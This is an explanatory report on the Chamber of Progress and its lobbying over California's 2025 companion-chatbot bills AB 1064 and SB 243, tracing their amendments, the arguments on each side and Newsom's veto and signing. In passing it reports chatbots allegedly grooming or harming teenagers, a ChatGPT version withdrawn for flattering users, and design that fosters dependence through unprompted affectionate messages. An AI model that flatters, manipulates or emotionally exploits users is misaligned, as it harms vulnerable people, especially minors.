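# The Chamber of Progress and California's 2025 bills on AI companion chatbots for minors

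## What is the Chamber of Progress, and why did California take up companion chatbots in 2025?

The Chamber of Progress is an American technology trade group based in McLean, Virginia. It lobbies Congress and state legislatures and describes itself as center-left. In 2025, it and other industry groups lobbied on two California bills about companion chatbots, AI programs that converse like a person and can keep up a relationship with a user over many sessions. The group opposed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering many of these chatbots to anyone under 18, while its chief executive publicly praised SB 243, a milder bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064 and signed SB 243 on October 13, 2025. Two organizations with similar names, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) and the US Chamber of Commerce, ran separate campaigns.

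### The group and its funders

Adam Kovacevich incorporated the group in November 2020 and launched it publicly in March 2021. He had led public policy at Google, run government relations for the scooter company Lime and worked for Democrats in Congress, as Axios reported in *Google alum launches new progressive tech coalition* (2021). Democrats had just taken control in Washington, and Kovacevich told Axios that the industry's long "political honeymoon" was over. He proposed that tech companies and lawmakers agree on rules.

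In remarks PYMNTS published in 2021, he explained "center-left": "we care about progressive goals, and we're not reflexively anti-business." At its launch the group promised to work on income inequality, the social safety net and climate change. It also took up the industry's usual concerns, such as defending Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Critics were skeptical of this combination from the start. The magazine Mother Jones wrote in April 2021 that the group's apparent strategy was to support key Democratic policies to fend off regulation. Whichever view is right, the label is obviously useful in Sacramento, where Democrats hold large majorities in both houses and where the governor and the legislators who introduced both chatbot bills were Democrats.

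The Chamber's founding partners in 2021 included Amazon, Google, Facebook, Twitter, Uber, DoorDash, Instacart and Zillow. *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (Bloomberg Government, August 2025) named the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Google, Apple and Amazon as members. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Cristiano Lima-Strong, Tech Policy Press, September 2025) named Google, Apple and Amazon as funders. Neither list includes Meta, which joined in 2021 as Facebook, but both lists are partial, so Meta may still have been a funder.

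Of these companies, Google had the most direct stake in the chatbot bills. Its Gemini chatbot is general-purpose and not sold mainly as a companion, but California defines companion chatbots by what they can do. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Google and six other companies to provide information about their safety practices for an inquiry into AI companions. The bills' effect on Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants, Alexa and Siri, is less clear, partly because late amendments to SB 243 exempted some smart speakers. Andreessen Horowitz, which had an interest as an investor, helped lead a separate coalition of AI startups that, as Lima-Strong found, bought advertisements against AB 1064.

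The group's position on a bill is not necessarily Google's. Kovacevich told Axios that the companies contribute money but do not sit on the board or vote on policy. The group repeats this at the foot of its press releases, including *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024), and adds that partners have no veto. These are the group's own assurances, and they cover only formal control. A company without a vote can still stop paying, and the group has had a policy of not disclosing how much it receives from its corporate donors.

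Chamber of Progress had already opposed a California AI bill, SB 1047, which addressed the safety of the most powerful AI models. In March 2024 it wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee, objecting that the bill regulated the models' developers instead of "problematic users, or even problematic applications" (Chamber of Progress, 2024). That August the group and at least seven other organizations asked Newsom to veto the bill, and he did. They argued that the harms it was meant to prevent were theoretical, but the damage to the state's economy would be real.

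### What a companion chatbot is

California law now defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs," according to a summary by staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The definition mentions two ways of meeting those needs, showing human-like features and sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions, and it has several exemptions. Because it refers to what a chatbot is capable of, a chatbot sold as a homework helper may arguably fit if a lonely teenager can confide in it every night.

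Three features largely sustain such a relationship: memory, a persona and unprompted messages. A language model, the kind of AI behind these products, generates each reply from the text it is given, and by itself it retains nothing from one conversation to the next. Operators therefore store details from earlier conversations and add them to the text behind the next reply, so the chatbot can ask, for example, how Tuesday's exam went. To maintain a persona, the software includes a description of the character's name, history and manner of speaking in every exchange, so the user meets the same character each time. Character.AI built its product around this idea, letting users create AI "characters" and talk to them. The app can also start a conversation itself by sending an unprompted message as a notification, which brings the user back.

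Privacy advocates have singled out these features as the way chatbots foster dependence. EPIC's *Civil Society Support for Youth AI Privacy Act Senate Commerce Letter* (2026), which supports a federal bill, objects to chatbots that repeatedly draw on a child's fears and private disclosures to deepen an artificial relationship. It also calls for limits on rewards for continued use and on typing bubbles, the moving dots that suggest a person is composing a reply. The letter is advocacy, and it is more useful for explaining how attachment could form than for showing how often it does.

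These features aren't unique to products sold as companions, since general-purpose chatbots can also have memory and adopt a persona. In an analysis of AB 1064, California legislative staff wrote that both kinds of chatbot can significantly affect users' mental health and that some users had reported becoming psychologically dependent on them. The staff also cited OpenAI's withdrawal, in spring 2025, of a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users too much. This overlap made the bills hard to draft, because a definition that excluded ChatGPT and Gemini would miss some of the conduct that worried lawmakers, while one that included them would cover products that students use for schoolwork.

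While the legislature was voting, the figure in circulation was that nearly three-quarters of teens had used AI companions. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that was campaigning for AB 1064, gave this figure in *Kids' Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064*. The figure includes teens who used a companion only once, so it is evidence of how many had tried one, not of attachment or harm. Still, it made companion chatbots hard to treat as a niche product.

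### The deaths behind the debate

Two teenagers' deaths by suicide shaped the debate in Sacramento. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that Sewell Setzer III died in 2024, at 14, after an extended relationship with a Character.AI chatbot, and that Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died in 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT.

Setzer's parents alleged that the chatbot exploited and sexually groomed their son. They settled with Character.AI in January 2026, but a settlement is not a finding that the allegations were true. The Raine family's suit against OpenAI was still pending in September 2026. By then, NPR had counted at least 75 lawsuits against AI developers over alleged harms from chatbots, many of them involving children. Such accusations had become widespread, but the number of lawsuits doesn't show how often a chatbot caused or worsened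 a crisis.

Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1064 on February 20, 2025, and it had passed the Assembly by the time the Raine family sued in August, so the bill did not begin as a response to both deaths. The original case for it was also broader than companion chatbots. *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025), the April analysis by staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, opens with AI systems in general that shape children's emotions and behavior without adequate safeguards, and names companion chatbots as one example. *Protecting Children from Harmful AI Chatbots*, Bauer-Kahan's page on the bill from the California Assembly Democratic Caucus, puts companion AI under "Emerging Risks," apart from a list of "Known Risks." Bauer-Kahan told Lima-Strong that the outcry over cases like these deaths had helped carry the bill through with votes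 from both parties. The deaths also weakened an objection that had been available against SB 1047, that the harm was theoretical, because parents were now describing harm to lawmakers.

California took up the issue partly because many of the chatbot companies are there, and advocates expected a California law to set the national standard. State Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, also said that lawmakers had "missed a window" to regulate social media while it was new, and that he did not want them to repeat the mistake. Congress had passed no law on the subject, although a Senate committee heard from bereaved parents in September 2025. New York had acted before California, in May, with a law requiring AI companions to have a protocol for users who talk about suicide and to tell users that they are dealing with AI.

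### The two bills

The final version of AB 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act, would have barred operators from making a companion chatbot available to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of listed harmful conduct, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual exchanges. The state attorney general and private individuals could have sued to enforce it, according to the summary in AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)*.

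SB 243 let minors keep using companion chatbots and regulated how companies run them for users of all ages. According to a later summary by staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, operators must tell users they are talking to an AI when someone could otherwise be misled, maintain a protocol against content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from directing minors to engage in sexual conduct. They must also warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors and, from July 2027, report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

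The legislature and the governor could approve both bills. Bauer-Kahan and Padilla each supported the other's bill and said they would welcome both being signed. The idea that the bills were competing came largely from outside groups, as children's advocates rallied behind AB 1064 and parts of the industry came to favor SB 243.

### How a bill moves through Sacramento

A California bill begins in its author's house, so AB 1064 started in the Assembly and SB 243 in the Senate. One or more policy committees hear the bill first. Before each hearing, committee staff write an analysis that explains the bill, sets out the arguments and lists the organizations that have formally declared support or opposition. Those opposed are the bill's registered opposition. If the bill would cost the state money, it then goes to the Appropriations Committee. After that, the full house votes. The other house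 repeats the process. If it changes the text, the first house must agree to the changes before the bill goes to the governor, who can sign or veto it.

AB 1064 had its first hearing on April 22, 2025, before the Assembly privacy committee, which Bauer-Kahan chaired. The Assembly passed it by 59 votes to 12 on June 2. In the Senate, it cleared the Judiciary Committee by 11 to 1 on July 15 and Appropriations by 5 to 2 on August 29, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's floor analysis, *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025). Both houses had approved the final text by mid-September, but Newsom vetoed it. The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but CalMatters' *AB 1064* shows that the item was struck from the file on January 22, 2026.

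AB 1064 changed a great deal late in the session. In July it regulated "covered products," which, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025) explains, included companion chatbots and other AI systems, such as those that collect children's biometric information or generate social scores on children. The California Senate Rules Committee still described the bill in those terms after the August 29 amendments. After the September 5 amendments, its staff described a prohibition on companion chatbots alone. An objection to AB 1064 from the summer may therefore concern provisions that were removed before the final vote.

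The Chamber of Progress stated its positions on bills in letters to committees and in testimony at hearings. The news organization CalMatters collects such records for each lobbying group, and its *Chamber Of Progress* lists one "last recorded position" per bill. That list doesn't show whether the group changed its position earlier, but the dated committee analyses can. Kovacevich compared the two chatbot bills and praised SB 243 in an opinion piece for the Times of San Diego, but newspaper opinion pieces are not formal positions.

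## What did the group argue against AB 1064, and did the arguments fit the bill?

The Chamber of Progress argued against AB 1064 mainly in an April 2025 letter to the Assembly and in Kovacevich's op-ed of August 27. Bauer-Kahan rewrote the bill between the two. The letter fairly described the April text. The op-ed combined the wide reach of that text with the outright ban that replaced it in May, but no version of the bill contained both. The op-ed's warning about medical devices had a basis in a clause of the summer text, but Bauer-Kahan dropped that clause nine days after the op-ed.

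### The letter against the standards board

In April, AB 1064 was a broad regulatory scheme modeled on the European Union's AI Act. It covered any AI system "intended to, or highly likely to, be" used by children, used to process their personal information or applied directly to them. A new nine-member body, the LEAD for Kids Standards Board, would have written rules by 2028 to sort these products into four levels of risk. Companies would have had to register and label every covered product and submit it to audits. They would also have had to assess high-risk products, such as software that evaluates pupils' learning, before and after release. They would have had to take reasonable steps to keep children from accessing products at the highest level, "prohibited risk."

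In a letter that Assembly privacy committee staff quoted for the April 22 hearing, the Chamber of Progress called the board proposed in AB 1064 "an excessive overreach" and complained that "9 unelected panelists" would make wide-ranging policy for California's most dynamic industry. The bill required the board's rules to be consistent with "widely accepted standards" of AI governance, but the group said none existed yet.

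Staff answered that the legislature may let an agency write rules unless it leaves fundamental policy questions to others or gives inadequate direction, and that courts apply this limit leniently. They thought the bill stayed within that limit because it defined the risk levels itself and named specific products that belonged in them. Staff of the Assembly Judiciary Committee, who attributed the objection to the Chamber of Progress, reached the same conclusion in an analysis that CalMatters reproduces. They still suggested that Bauer-Kahan consider adding procedural safeguards.

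That is a good answer to a constitutional challenge, but the group was also making a practical point. The bill would have required the board to follow accepted standards, but the field had none, so the board would have had to choose its own. "Unelected" was also accurate, although the governor and legislative leaders would have appointed the members, and one seat was for an AI developer or a company representative. The letter gave less weight to the fact that the bill itself already listed the main uses that were too risky for children, including certain companion chatbots.

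Amendments in May made the dispute moot by removing the board, along with the registry, labels and audits. Common Sense Media and Fairplay, another children's advocacy group that supported the bill, said it was narrowed because of the state's budget problems. Senate Judiciary Committee staff still listed the Chamber of Progress as a registered opponent in their analysis for the July 15 hearing, but they quoted a separate industry coalition's reasons and none of the group's.

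### From risk levels to a ban

The May text defined a covered product much more narrowly. It could be a companion chatbot that could foreseeably do one of three things: attempt to provide a child with mental health therapy, cause a harmful ongoing emotional attachment, or manipulate the child into harmful behavior. Or it could be an AI system used in one of four ways:

- to collect or process a child's biometric information, except to confirm the child's identity with a parent's consent for purposes such as unlocking a device
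- to generate a social score for a child
- to assess a child's emotional state, except in a medical setting with a parent's consent or when needed for emergency care
- to scrape images of children's faces from the internet or surveillance footage without a parent's consent

Companies could not produce or commercially use a covered product intended for children. They had to take reasonable steps to keep children from using covered products meant for other users.

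These categories came from the "prohibited risk" list in the April bill, but without one of its exceptions. Under the April version, an otherwise prohibited product would have counted as high-risk, and so stayed legal, if it was strictly necessary for a child's health or safety. The privacy committee's staff had therefore concluded that "no AI product is truly banned under the bill." That was no longer true after May, when the bill covered far fewer products but treated them more harshly. Further amendments in July mostly made the bill slightly narrower, for example by limiting the rule on scraping to cases where the company knew that the face was a child's.

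The penalties changed less. In each version, the attorney general could seek $25,000 per violation, and a child who suffered actual harm could sue for legal fees and damages, including punitive damages.

### The August op-ed

The July text of AB 1064 was the current version when Kovacevich wrote in the Times of San Diego that the bill banned "covered AI systems," a category including "any AI that might possibly be used by minors." He added, "You'd be hard-pressed to find an AI tool that doesn't fit that definition." He gave examples from medicine, education and mental health, and presented SB 243 as the better bill.

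The claim about "any AI" is closer to the April definition, which did depend on whether children were likely to use a product. Even then, "highly likely" was a stricter standard than "might possibly," and most covered products would have faced paperwork and audits instead of a ban. By August the definition depended on what a system did, and most AI tools did none of the listed things.

Kovacevich's medical examples were stronger. He warned that the bill's definition of biometric data could lead to bans on AI that detects cardiac warning signs or dangerous drops in blood sugar. AB 1064 borrowed that definition from California's consumer privacy law, and it covers physiological characteristics that are used, or intended to be used, to establish a person's identity. A glucose monitor reads blood sugar to prevent a medical emergency, so it should fall outside that wording. But the definition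 also lists "sleep, health, or exercise data that contain identifying information," and a monitor normally stores its readings under a patient's name. A cautious manufacturer could reasonably have worried, especially since the biometric clause had no medical exception and the bill's general exception for health and safety had been removed in May.

Kovacevich also cited the biometric definition when he objected to the bill's effect on systems that scan social media for signs that a teenager is suicidal. The clause on emotional states was the more obvious problem for those systems, because its exceptions for medical settings and emergency care would not cover a social media feed.

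He also objected that the bill banned attempts to provide therapy but did not define therapy. He asked whether the ban would cover a meditation app, a mood tracker for children working with a therapist, or a chatbot answering questions about anxiety. The missing definition was a real gap, but the therapy clause applied only to companion chatbots, so it would not have covered an app that only played guided meditations.

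### Four products under three versions

Four imaginary products show how much the outcome under AB 1064 depended on the date. They are a glucose monitor that uses AI to predict low blood sugar, a reading tutor that adjusts its exercises to a child's mistakes, a mood tracker that uses AI to look for patterns in the feelings a child records between therapy sessions, and a general-purpose chatbot with memory that is open to users of all ages. No court or regulator applied the bill, so the outcomes for these products are interpretations of its text.

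| Product | April | May to late August | September 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose monitor | Covered, but legal under the health exception even if its readings were biometric | Banned for children if its readings were biometric; otherwise not covered | Not covered |
| Reading tutor | Covered and high-risk; legal with assessments | Not covered | Not covered |
| Mood tracker | Covered; legal in a medical setting with consent, or if strictly necessary for health | Probably banned, unless home use counted as a medical setting | Not covered, unless it conversed like a companion |
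| General-purpose chatbot | Covered; off-limits to children if it was a companion chatbot that could foreseeably cause a listed harm | Covered only if it was such a companion chatbot, and then off-limits to children | Covered if it had three relationship features; open to minors only if it passed the "foreseeably capable" test |

The op-ed had a case about tutoring systems and tools that detect dyslexia, but overstated it. Kovacevich called them "the very systems AB 1064 would chill or prevent outright," but the summer text restricted an ordinary tutoring system less than the April text had. That would change if the system recorded a child reading aloud, since voice recordings can count as biometric information, or if it watched for frustration to adjust the lesson. Dyslexia software that relied on voice recordings would have raised the same question.

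The summer text restricted the monitor and the mood tracker more than the other two texts did. A reader who knew only the April bill would have underestimated the risk to these tools.

### What the September amendments removed

Bauer-Kahan amended the bill again on August 29, two days after the op-ed appeared. A chatbot now counted as a companion only if it kept up a persona that offered companionship or purported to provide therapy, and the therapy clause no longer applied where a mental health professional directed the treatment. This addressed part of Kovacevich's objection about therapy. The California Senate Rules Committee's analysis of that version shows that the biometric clause remained.

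It was removed on September 5, when the bill was narrowed to companion chatbots. The new definition covered generative AI systems that simulate a sustained humanlike relationship by doing all three of the following: remembering earlier interactions and preferences to personalize the conversation, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and sustaining a dialogue about personal matters. It exempted customer service bots, internal business tools, and systems designed and marketed solely for efficiency, research or technical assistance.

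This resolved the objection about glucose and cardiac monitors and nearly all of the one about education. The objection about therapy still applied in part, because a companion chatbot could not offer a child therapy without direct supervision by a licensed or credentialed professional. The last amendment arguably widened the bill again for general-purpose chatbots. ChatGPT does not normally present itself as a friend or a therapist, so it might have fallen outside the August 29 definition. The new definition did not require a chatbot to present itself as a persona, and legislative staff wrote in the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) that it included general-purpose chatbots that simulate sustained humanlike relationships.

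The California Senate Rules Committee still listed the Chamber of Progress among the bill's registered opponents on September 8. Lima-Strong found that copies of the group's op-ed circulated in the legislature in the weeks before the final votes, and that the startup coalition's advertisements prominently featured its argument. In his article, published after the amendments, he presents the "hard-pressed" line as a criticism of how the bill described AI companions, although Kovacevich had written it about "covered AI systems," a definition no longer in the bill.

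Other opponents also kept using old objections. After the veto, the trade group TechNet said the bill had threatened "potentially life-saving medical treatments," according to Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*. That claim was arguable in August, but it is hard to see how it applied to the bill Newsom vetoed.

### Could any chatbot pass the final test?

The best remaining objection concerned the test itself. A company could offer a companion chatbot to minors only if it was "not foreseeably capable" of six kinds of conduct:

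- encouraging self-harm, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating
- offering unsupervised therapy, or discouraging a child from seeking help
- encouraging a child to harm others or break the law
- engaging in sexually explicit interactions
- putting validation of the user's beliefs or desires ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety
- optimizing for engagement at the expense of these safeguards

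A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another tech trade group, argued that no general-purpose model could meet this standard without shutting out everyone under 18. As quoted by the California Legislature's staff, the coalition warned that weight-loss tips that would help most users might encourage disordered eating in a user with an undisclosed eating disorder. That is a real difficulty, although ordinary advice on healthy eating is different from "encouraging" disordered eating. The staff also quoted the coalition asking what a chatbot should tell a seven-year-old who wants to know whether Santa is real. A kind answer would arguably put the child's beliefs ahead of factual accuracy, which the clause on validation prohibited.

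Critics sometimes overstated that clause. According to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025), they said the bill would have required chatbots to give factually accurate responses. The clause concerned flattering a user at the expense of the truth, so a factual error alone would not have broken it. Still, a court would have had to decide what was true before deciding whether a chatbot had put flattery ahead of the truth.

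A language model can answer the same question differently each time, and users can phrase a request in countless ways, so testing can find failures but can't prove that none remain. The word "foreseeably" would have limited a company's responsibility to conduct it could reasonably anticipate. But by September 2025 the failures were well known, and according to the bill's own findings, safety measures become less effective in long conversations. A company that allowed long conversations would have struggled to call a failure unforeseeable. The bill also didn't protect a company that had tested its product carefully and still missed a failure.

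Bauer-Kahan answered that this was the purpose of the bill. She told Lima-Strong that chatbots released to children should be "safe by design" and should not "do the most harmful things." *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids*, a fact sheet from the bill's sponsor, Common Sense Media, describes AB 1064 as restricting only companion chatbots that lack safety guardrails for minors. On her page about the bill, Bauer-Kahan likewise promises that it "is not going after these learning benefits." These replies explain the bill's aim but not how much safety would have been enough.

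The definition suggests a better reply, because a chatbot had to have all three relationship features to count as a companion. A company could have given minors a version without one of them, for instance by stopping it from asking unprompted questions about feelings, and students could then have kept a chatbot for homework. CCIA disputed that this would be easy. Its *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Veto Request* (2025) pointed out that the bill did not define "emotion-based" and argued that even a chatbot checking whether a user needed anything might qualify.

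A court could have read the phrase more sensibly. On balance, the objection shows that the test was poorly defined, but it is less convincing as proof that the bill would have banned general-purpose chatbots for minors. Even without a ban, some companies might have shut minors out to avoid the penalties, and Newsom also cited the risk of an unintended ban when he vetoed the bill.

### The coalition's other arguments

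The Chamber of Progress often appears beside CCIA in lists of opponents, but their arguments should be treated separately. The Chamber did not sign CCIA's August 18 letter to the Senate Appropriations Committee, *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids* (2025), or the September 19 veto request. The same five organizations signed both: CCIA, TechNet, CalChamber, CalBroadband and the Civil Justice Association of California. In his op-ed, Kovacevich shares their complaint about vague definitions but does not mention the First Amendment, age verification or private lawsuits.

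The August letter had a fair point about vagueness. The summer version of the bill defined a companion chatbot as one that would foreseeably meet a user's "social needs," but didn't define that term, and CCIA argued that a polite tech support bot might qualify. The September text exempted customer service bots. In its veto request, the coalition thanked lawmakers for this exemption but used the tech support bot as an example again. It also criticized the phrase "intended to be used," which the amendments had deleted. Kovacevich had at least written before the September changes, but the coalition sent its request two weeks after them.

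CCIA also warned that companies would demand intrusive proof of age, because it was foreseeable that some children would pose as adults. The final text largely addressed this concern. Until 2027, an operator would have been responsible only if it actually knew that a user was a child. After that, the bill required it to have "reasonably determined" that a user was not a child. This would probably have led to some form of age check, but a company would not have been in breach if a child got past a reasonable one.

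The coalition expected lawyers to stretch the bill's language in private lawsuits. In April it imagined one parent suing because a chatbot exposed a child to Ayn Rand and another suing over Karl Marx. Assembly Judiciary staff replied, in the analysis on CalMatters, that a family would have to prove actual harm and that the bill set no fixed damages per violation. The final text further required the harm to result from a violation, not merely from using a covered product, though punitive damages remained possible.

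The First Amendment argument was more serious. CCIA's *Floor Alert*, which addressed a version from before the September amendments, compared the bill to California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The US Supreme Court struck down that ban in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). On this view, minors have a right to receive information, and the state was restricting that right out of moral concern without evidence of harm. The coalition's own evidence was thin. In April it cited a study that found no growing link between teenagers' use of digital technology and mental health problems, but conceded that no such study had examined chatbots directly.

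Assembly Judiciary staff thought the bill would probably survive a challenge because it regulated how AI systems were designed and used, regardless of the ideas they expressed. Staff were analyzing the April version, and that defense fits the final version less well. Several of the six prohibitions in the September text concern what a chatbot says to a child, such as encouraging drug use or validating a false belief, and courts are usually more suspicious of laws that single out speech by its content. The same amendments also limited the bill to more clearly dangerous conduct, which would have helped the state justify it, but the bill was vetoed and no court had to decide the question.

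## Did the group oppose SB 243 or support it?

Kovacevich publicly praised SB 243, but the Chamber of Progress does not appear among the bill's registered opponents or supporters. The version he praised in August 2025 restricted addictive design and required independent audits. Amendments removed both provisions eight days later, and several children's groups withdrew their support. The group could probably have accepted SB 243, and it also used the bill to argue against AB 1064.

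### The formal record

In April 2025, while the Chamber of Progress was writing to the Assembly against AB 1064, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243* (2025) listed four opponents of Padilla's bill: CalChamber, CCIA, TechNet and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group. The Chamber of Progress was not among them, nor was it on the July 8 list in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025), the July 15 list in the Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 243* (2025) or the September 10 list in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025). CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025), which compiles positions on the bill, does not include the group either.

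These lists are imperfect. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI regulation, was a registered supporter in July but was missing from the list by September, even though its co-founder welcomed the signing of the bill as "an important first step" in a press release from the Office of Senator Padilla. Still, a clerical error is unlikely to explain the Chamber's absence from four lists over five months.

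Lima-Strong found that the Chamber of Progress reported spending nearly $200,000 to lobby the California legislature in the first half of 2025, and that it lobbied on both chatbot bills, among many others. California's lobbying filings list the bills a group worked on but not which side it took. The Chamber may have been asking for changes to SB 243 without opposing it outright.

Lima-Strong also reported that several industry groups came to back SB 243 after first opposing both bills. That fits CCIA well, but his evidence for the Chamber of Progress is the op-ed, which shows that Kovacevich liked the bill in August but doesn't show that the group had ever opposed it.

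### How the bill changed

Padilla's bill went through five rounds of amendments, and the early ones mostly strengthened it. The March amendments added a suicide protocol and a private right of action, and extended the bill's limits on addictive design from minors to all users. The July 3 version was current when Kovacevich wrote his op-ed.

| Provision | As introduced, January 30 | July 3 | As passed |
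|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered | User-created AI characters; no exemptions | Companion chatbots, defined by what they can do; customer service bots exempt | Same definition; more exemptions for business tools, some video game bots and some smart speakers |
| Telling users it is AI | Periodic reminders | At the start of every interaction and every three hours | When a reasonable person would be misled; always for known minors, with a reminder every three hours to take a break |
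| Addictive design | Reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and encouraging more use, for minors | Same, for all users | No limits |
| Suicide and self-harm | No protocol | Published protocol for responding to users, including crisis referrals | Published protocol for preventing harmful content, including crisis referrals |
| Sexual content | No rule | No rule | Reasonable measures to protect known minors |
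| Annual report | Minors' suicidal thoughts, attempts and deaths; times a chatbot raised suicide | Users' suicidal thoughts; times a chatbot raised suicide | Crisis referrals issued; descriptions of protocols |
| Audits | Regular, by a third party | Regular, by an independent third party, with a public summary | None |
| Private right of action | None | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Same |
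| Start | No delayed dates | No delayed dates | January 2026; reports from July 2027 |

Most of the cuts to the bill came in the September 4 amendments, but not every change weakened it. The rule on sexual content was new, and the suicide protocol became broader in one respect, because it now had to address what the chatbot produced as well as what the user said. However, the final law no longer required a count of how often chatbots raised suicide, which would have helped the state judge whether the protocols worked.

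Legal caution may explain some of the cuts. In July, Assembly Judiciary Committee staff warned that making companies count conversations about suicide might be unconstitutional compelled speech. They cited *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated categories such as hate speech. Staff thought SB 243's requirement was more limited, but noted that Padilla was interested in refining it.

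### What happened to the features Kovacevich praised

In the Times of San Diego, Kovacevich called SB 243 "practical, targeted, and workable." He named three of its safeguards: clear disclosures when children are talking to AI, restrictions on "manipulative or addictive design," and mandatory reporting when issues such as suicidal ideation come up.

The final version of SB 243 kept the disclosures for children, but only when the company knows that the user is a minor. It weakened and delayed the reporting requirement and dropped the restrictions on addictive design.

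That clause had required companies to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals. People keep playing slot machines partly because they don't know when the next win will come, and a companion chatbot can use affection in a similar way. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave the example of an unsolicited "I miss you" sent to draw an inactive user back. The clause also covered "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates," which could describe much of ordinary product design.

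EFF objected that the clause restricted speech to adults as well as children, and argued that the state would have to show a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule. Limiting the clause to minors, as the original bill did, would have answered part of that objection, but the amendments deleted the clause instead. The closest remaining provision in the final law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), is a reminder to take a break, which known minors must receive by default every three hours. The reminder may help a teenager stop, but it doesn't restrict how companies design chatbots to keep teenagers talking.

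The deletion attracted little attention. A staff summary of the amendments in the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025) mentions the weaker notifications, the removal of audits and the new exemptions, but not the removal of the limits on design. The final Senate analysis reprinted EFF's objection to the clause even though the clause was no longer in the bill.

### Why the children's groups withdrew

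Common Sense Media, the Tech Oversight Project and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics withdrew their support for SB 243 days before the final vote. The bill had eight registered supporters in July, and by September 10 the Office of Senate Floor Analyses listed three.

In a letter that California Legislature staff quoted, the Tech Oversight Project objected that the amendments weakened protections for users, exempted products such as video games and Amazon's Alexa speakers, eliminated independent audits and delayed reporting until July 2027. It somewhat overstated the exemptions. The video game exemption covers only bots that talk only about the game and cannot discuss subjects such as self-harm or sex, and a smart speaker loses its exemption if it sustains a relationship with the user.

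Its complaint about age was stronger. The protections for minors apply only when a company "knows" that a user is a minor, and the law doesn't require companies to check. A company that never asks users their age may therefore not have to give a 13-year-old any more protection than an adult.

The pediatricians had a particular reason to be disappointed, because their earlier letter of support had singled out the limits on unpredictable rewards, the part of the bill that Kovacevich later praised as a restriction on addictive design. After the amendments, they warned that the bill could give families a false sense of security and risked becoming "an empty gesture" without provisions such as the audits, Lima-Strong reported. Common Sense Media's chief executive Jim Steyer called what had happened to SB 243 "very disappointing" and described AB 1064 as "the bill that matters."

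Padilla defended the compromise as necessary to get a law enacted. He told Lima-Strong that he would want "the strongest possible protections," but that the legislature has to pass a bill and the governor has to sign it. He also wanted protections in place by January.

The votes suggest that winning over the governor was harder than winning over the Assembly. The stronger July version had cleared three Assembly committees by votes of 11 to 1, 9 to 1 and 13 to 1. Two people briefed on the talks told Lima-Strong that the recent amendments were made in consultation with Newsom's office, and Padilla confirmed that he had been working with it. Padilla did get a law, but he may have given up more than he needed to, since it is unclear whether Newsom would have vetoed the July version.

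### Where the rest of the industry stood

Before the amendments, a coalition led by TechNet objected mainly that SB 243 defined companion chatbots too broadly, required reminders that were unnecessary for general-purpose chatbots, imposed costly reports and audits, and included a private right of action that was too punitive. The September amendments at least largely addressed the complaints about reminders and audits, but they did not remove general-purpose chatbots from the bill. The new exemption for productivity and research tools covers only bots used solely for those purposes, and people use ChatGPT for many other things.

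Lecher reported in *Regulate AI chatbots* that CCIA had testified against SB 243 but changed its position after the late amendments. One of its policy managers told Lima-Strong that the bill had become "more of a reasonable and tailored approach" than AB 1064. According to the Daily Journal's *Tech groups ask Newsom to veto child chatbot restriction bills* (2025), CCIA confirmed it would ask for a veto of AB 1064 and said it expected TechNet to request one for SB 243.

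TechNet was less satisfied with SB 243. It acknowledged that the bill set "clearer rules" than AB 1064 but still had "concerns with its approach." The American Innovators Network, the startup coalition that Andreessen Horowitz helped lead, asked Newsom to veto both bills. It told him that SB 243 "opens the door to speculative lawsuits" that small companies could not easily absorb.

That fear had some basis, because defending even a weak lawsuit is expensive. But people can sue under SB 243 only if a violation has injured them. Assembly Committee on Judiciary staff explained that a person could not sue over a missed notification unless it led to tangible harm, such as a worsened mental health condition.

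The Chamber of Progress was therefore among the industry groups more favorable to SB 243, and among the earlier ones to support it. Kovacevich endorsed the bill while it still contained the audits and the limits on design, whereas CCIA became more favorable after winning concessions.

### A real preference or a tactic?

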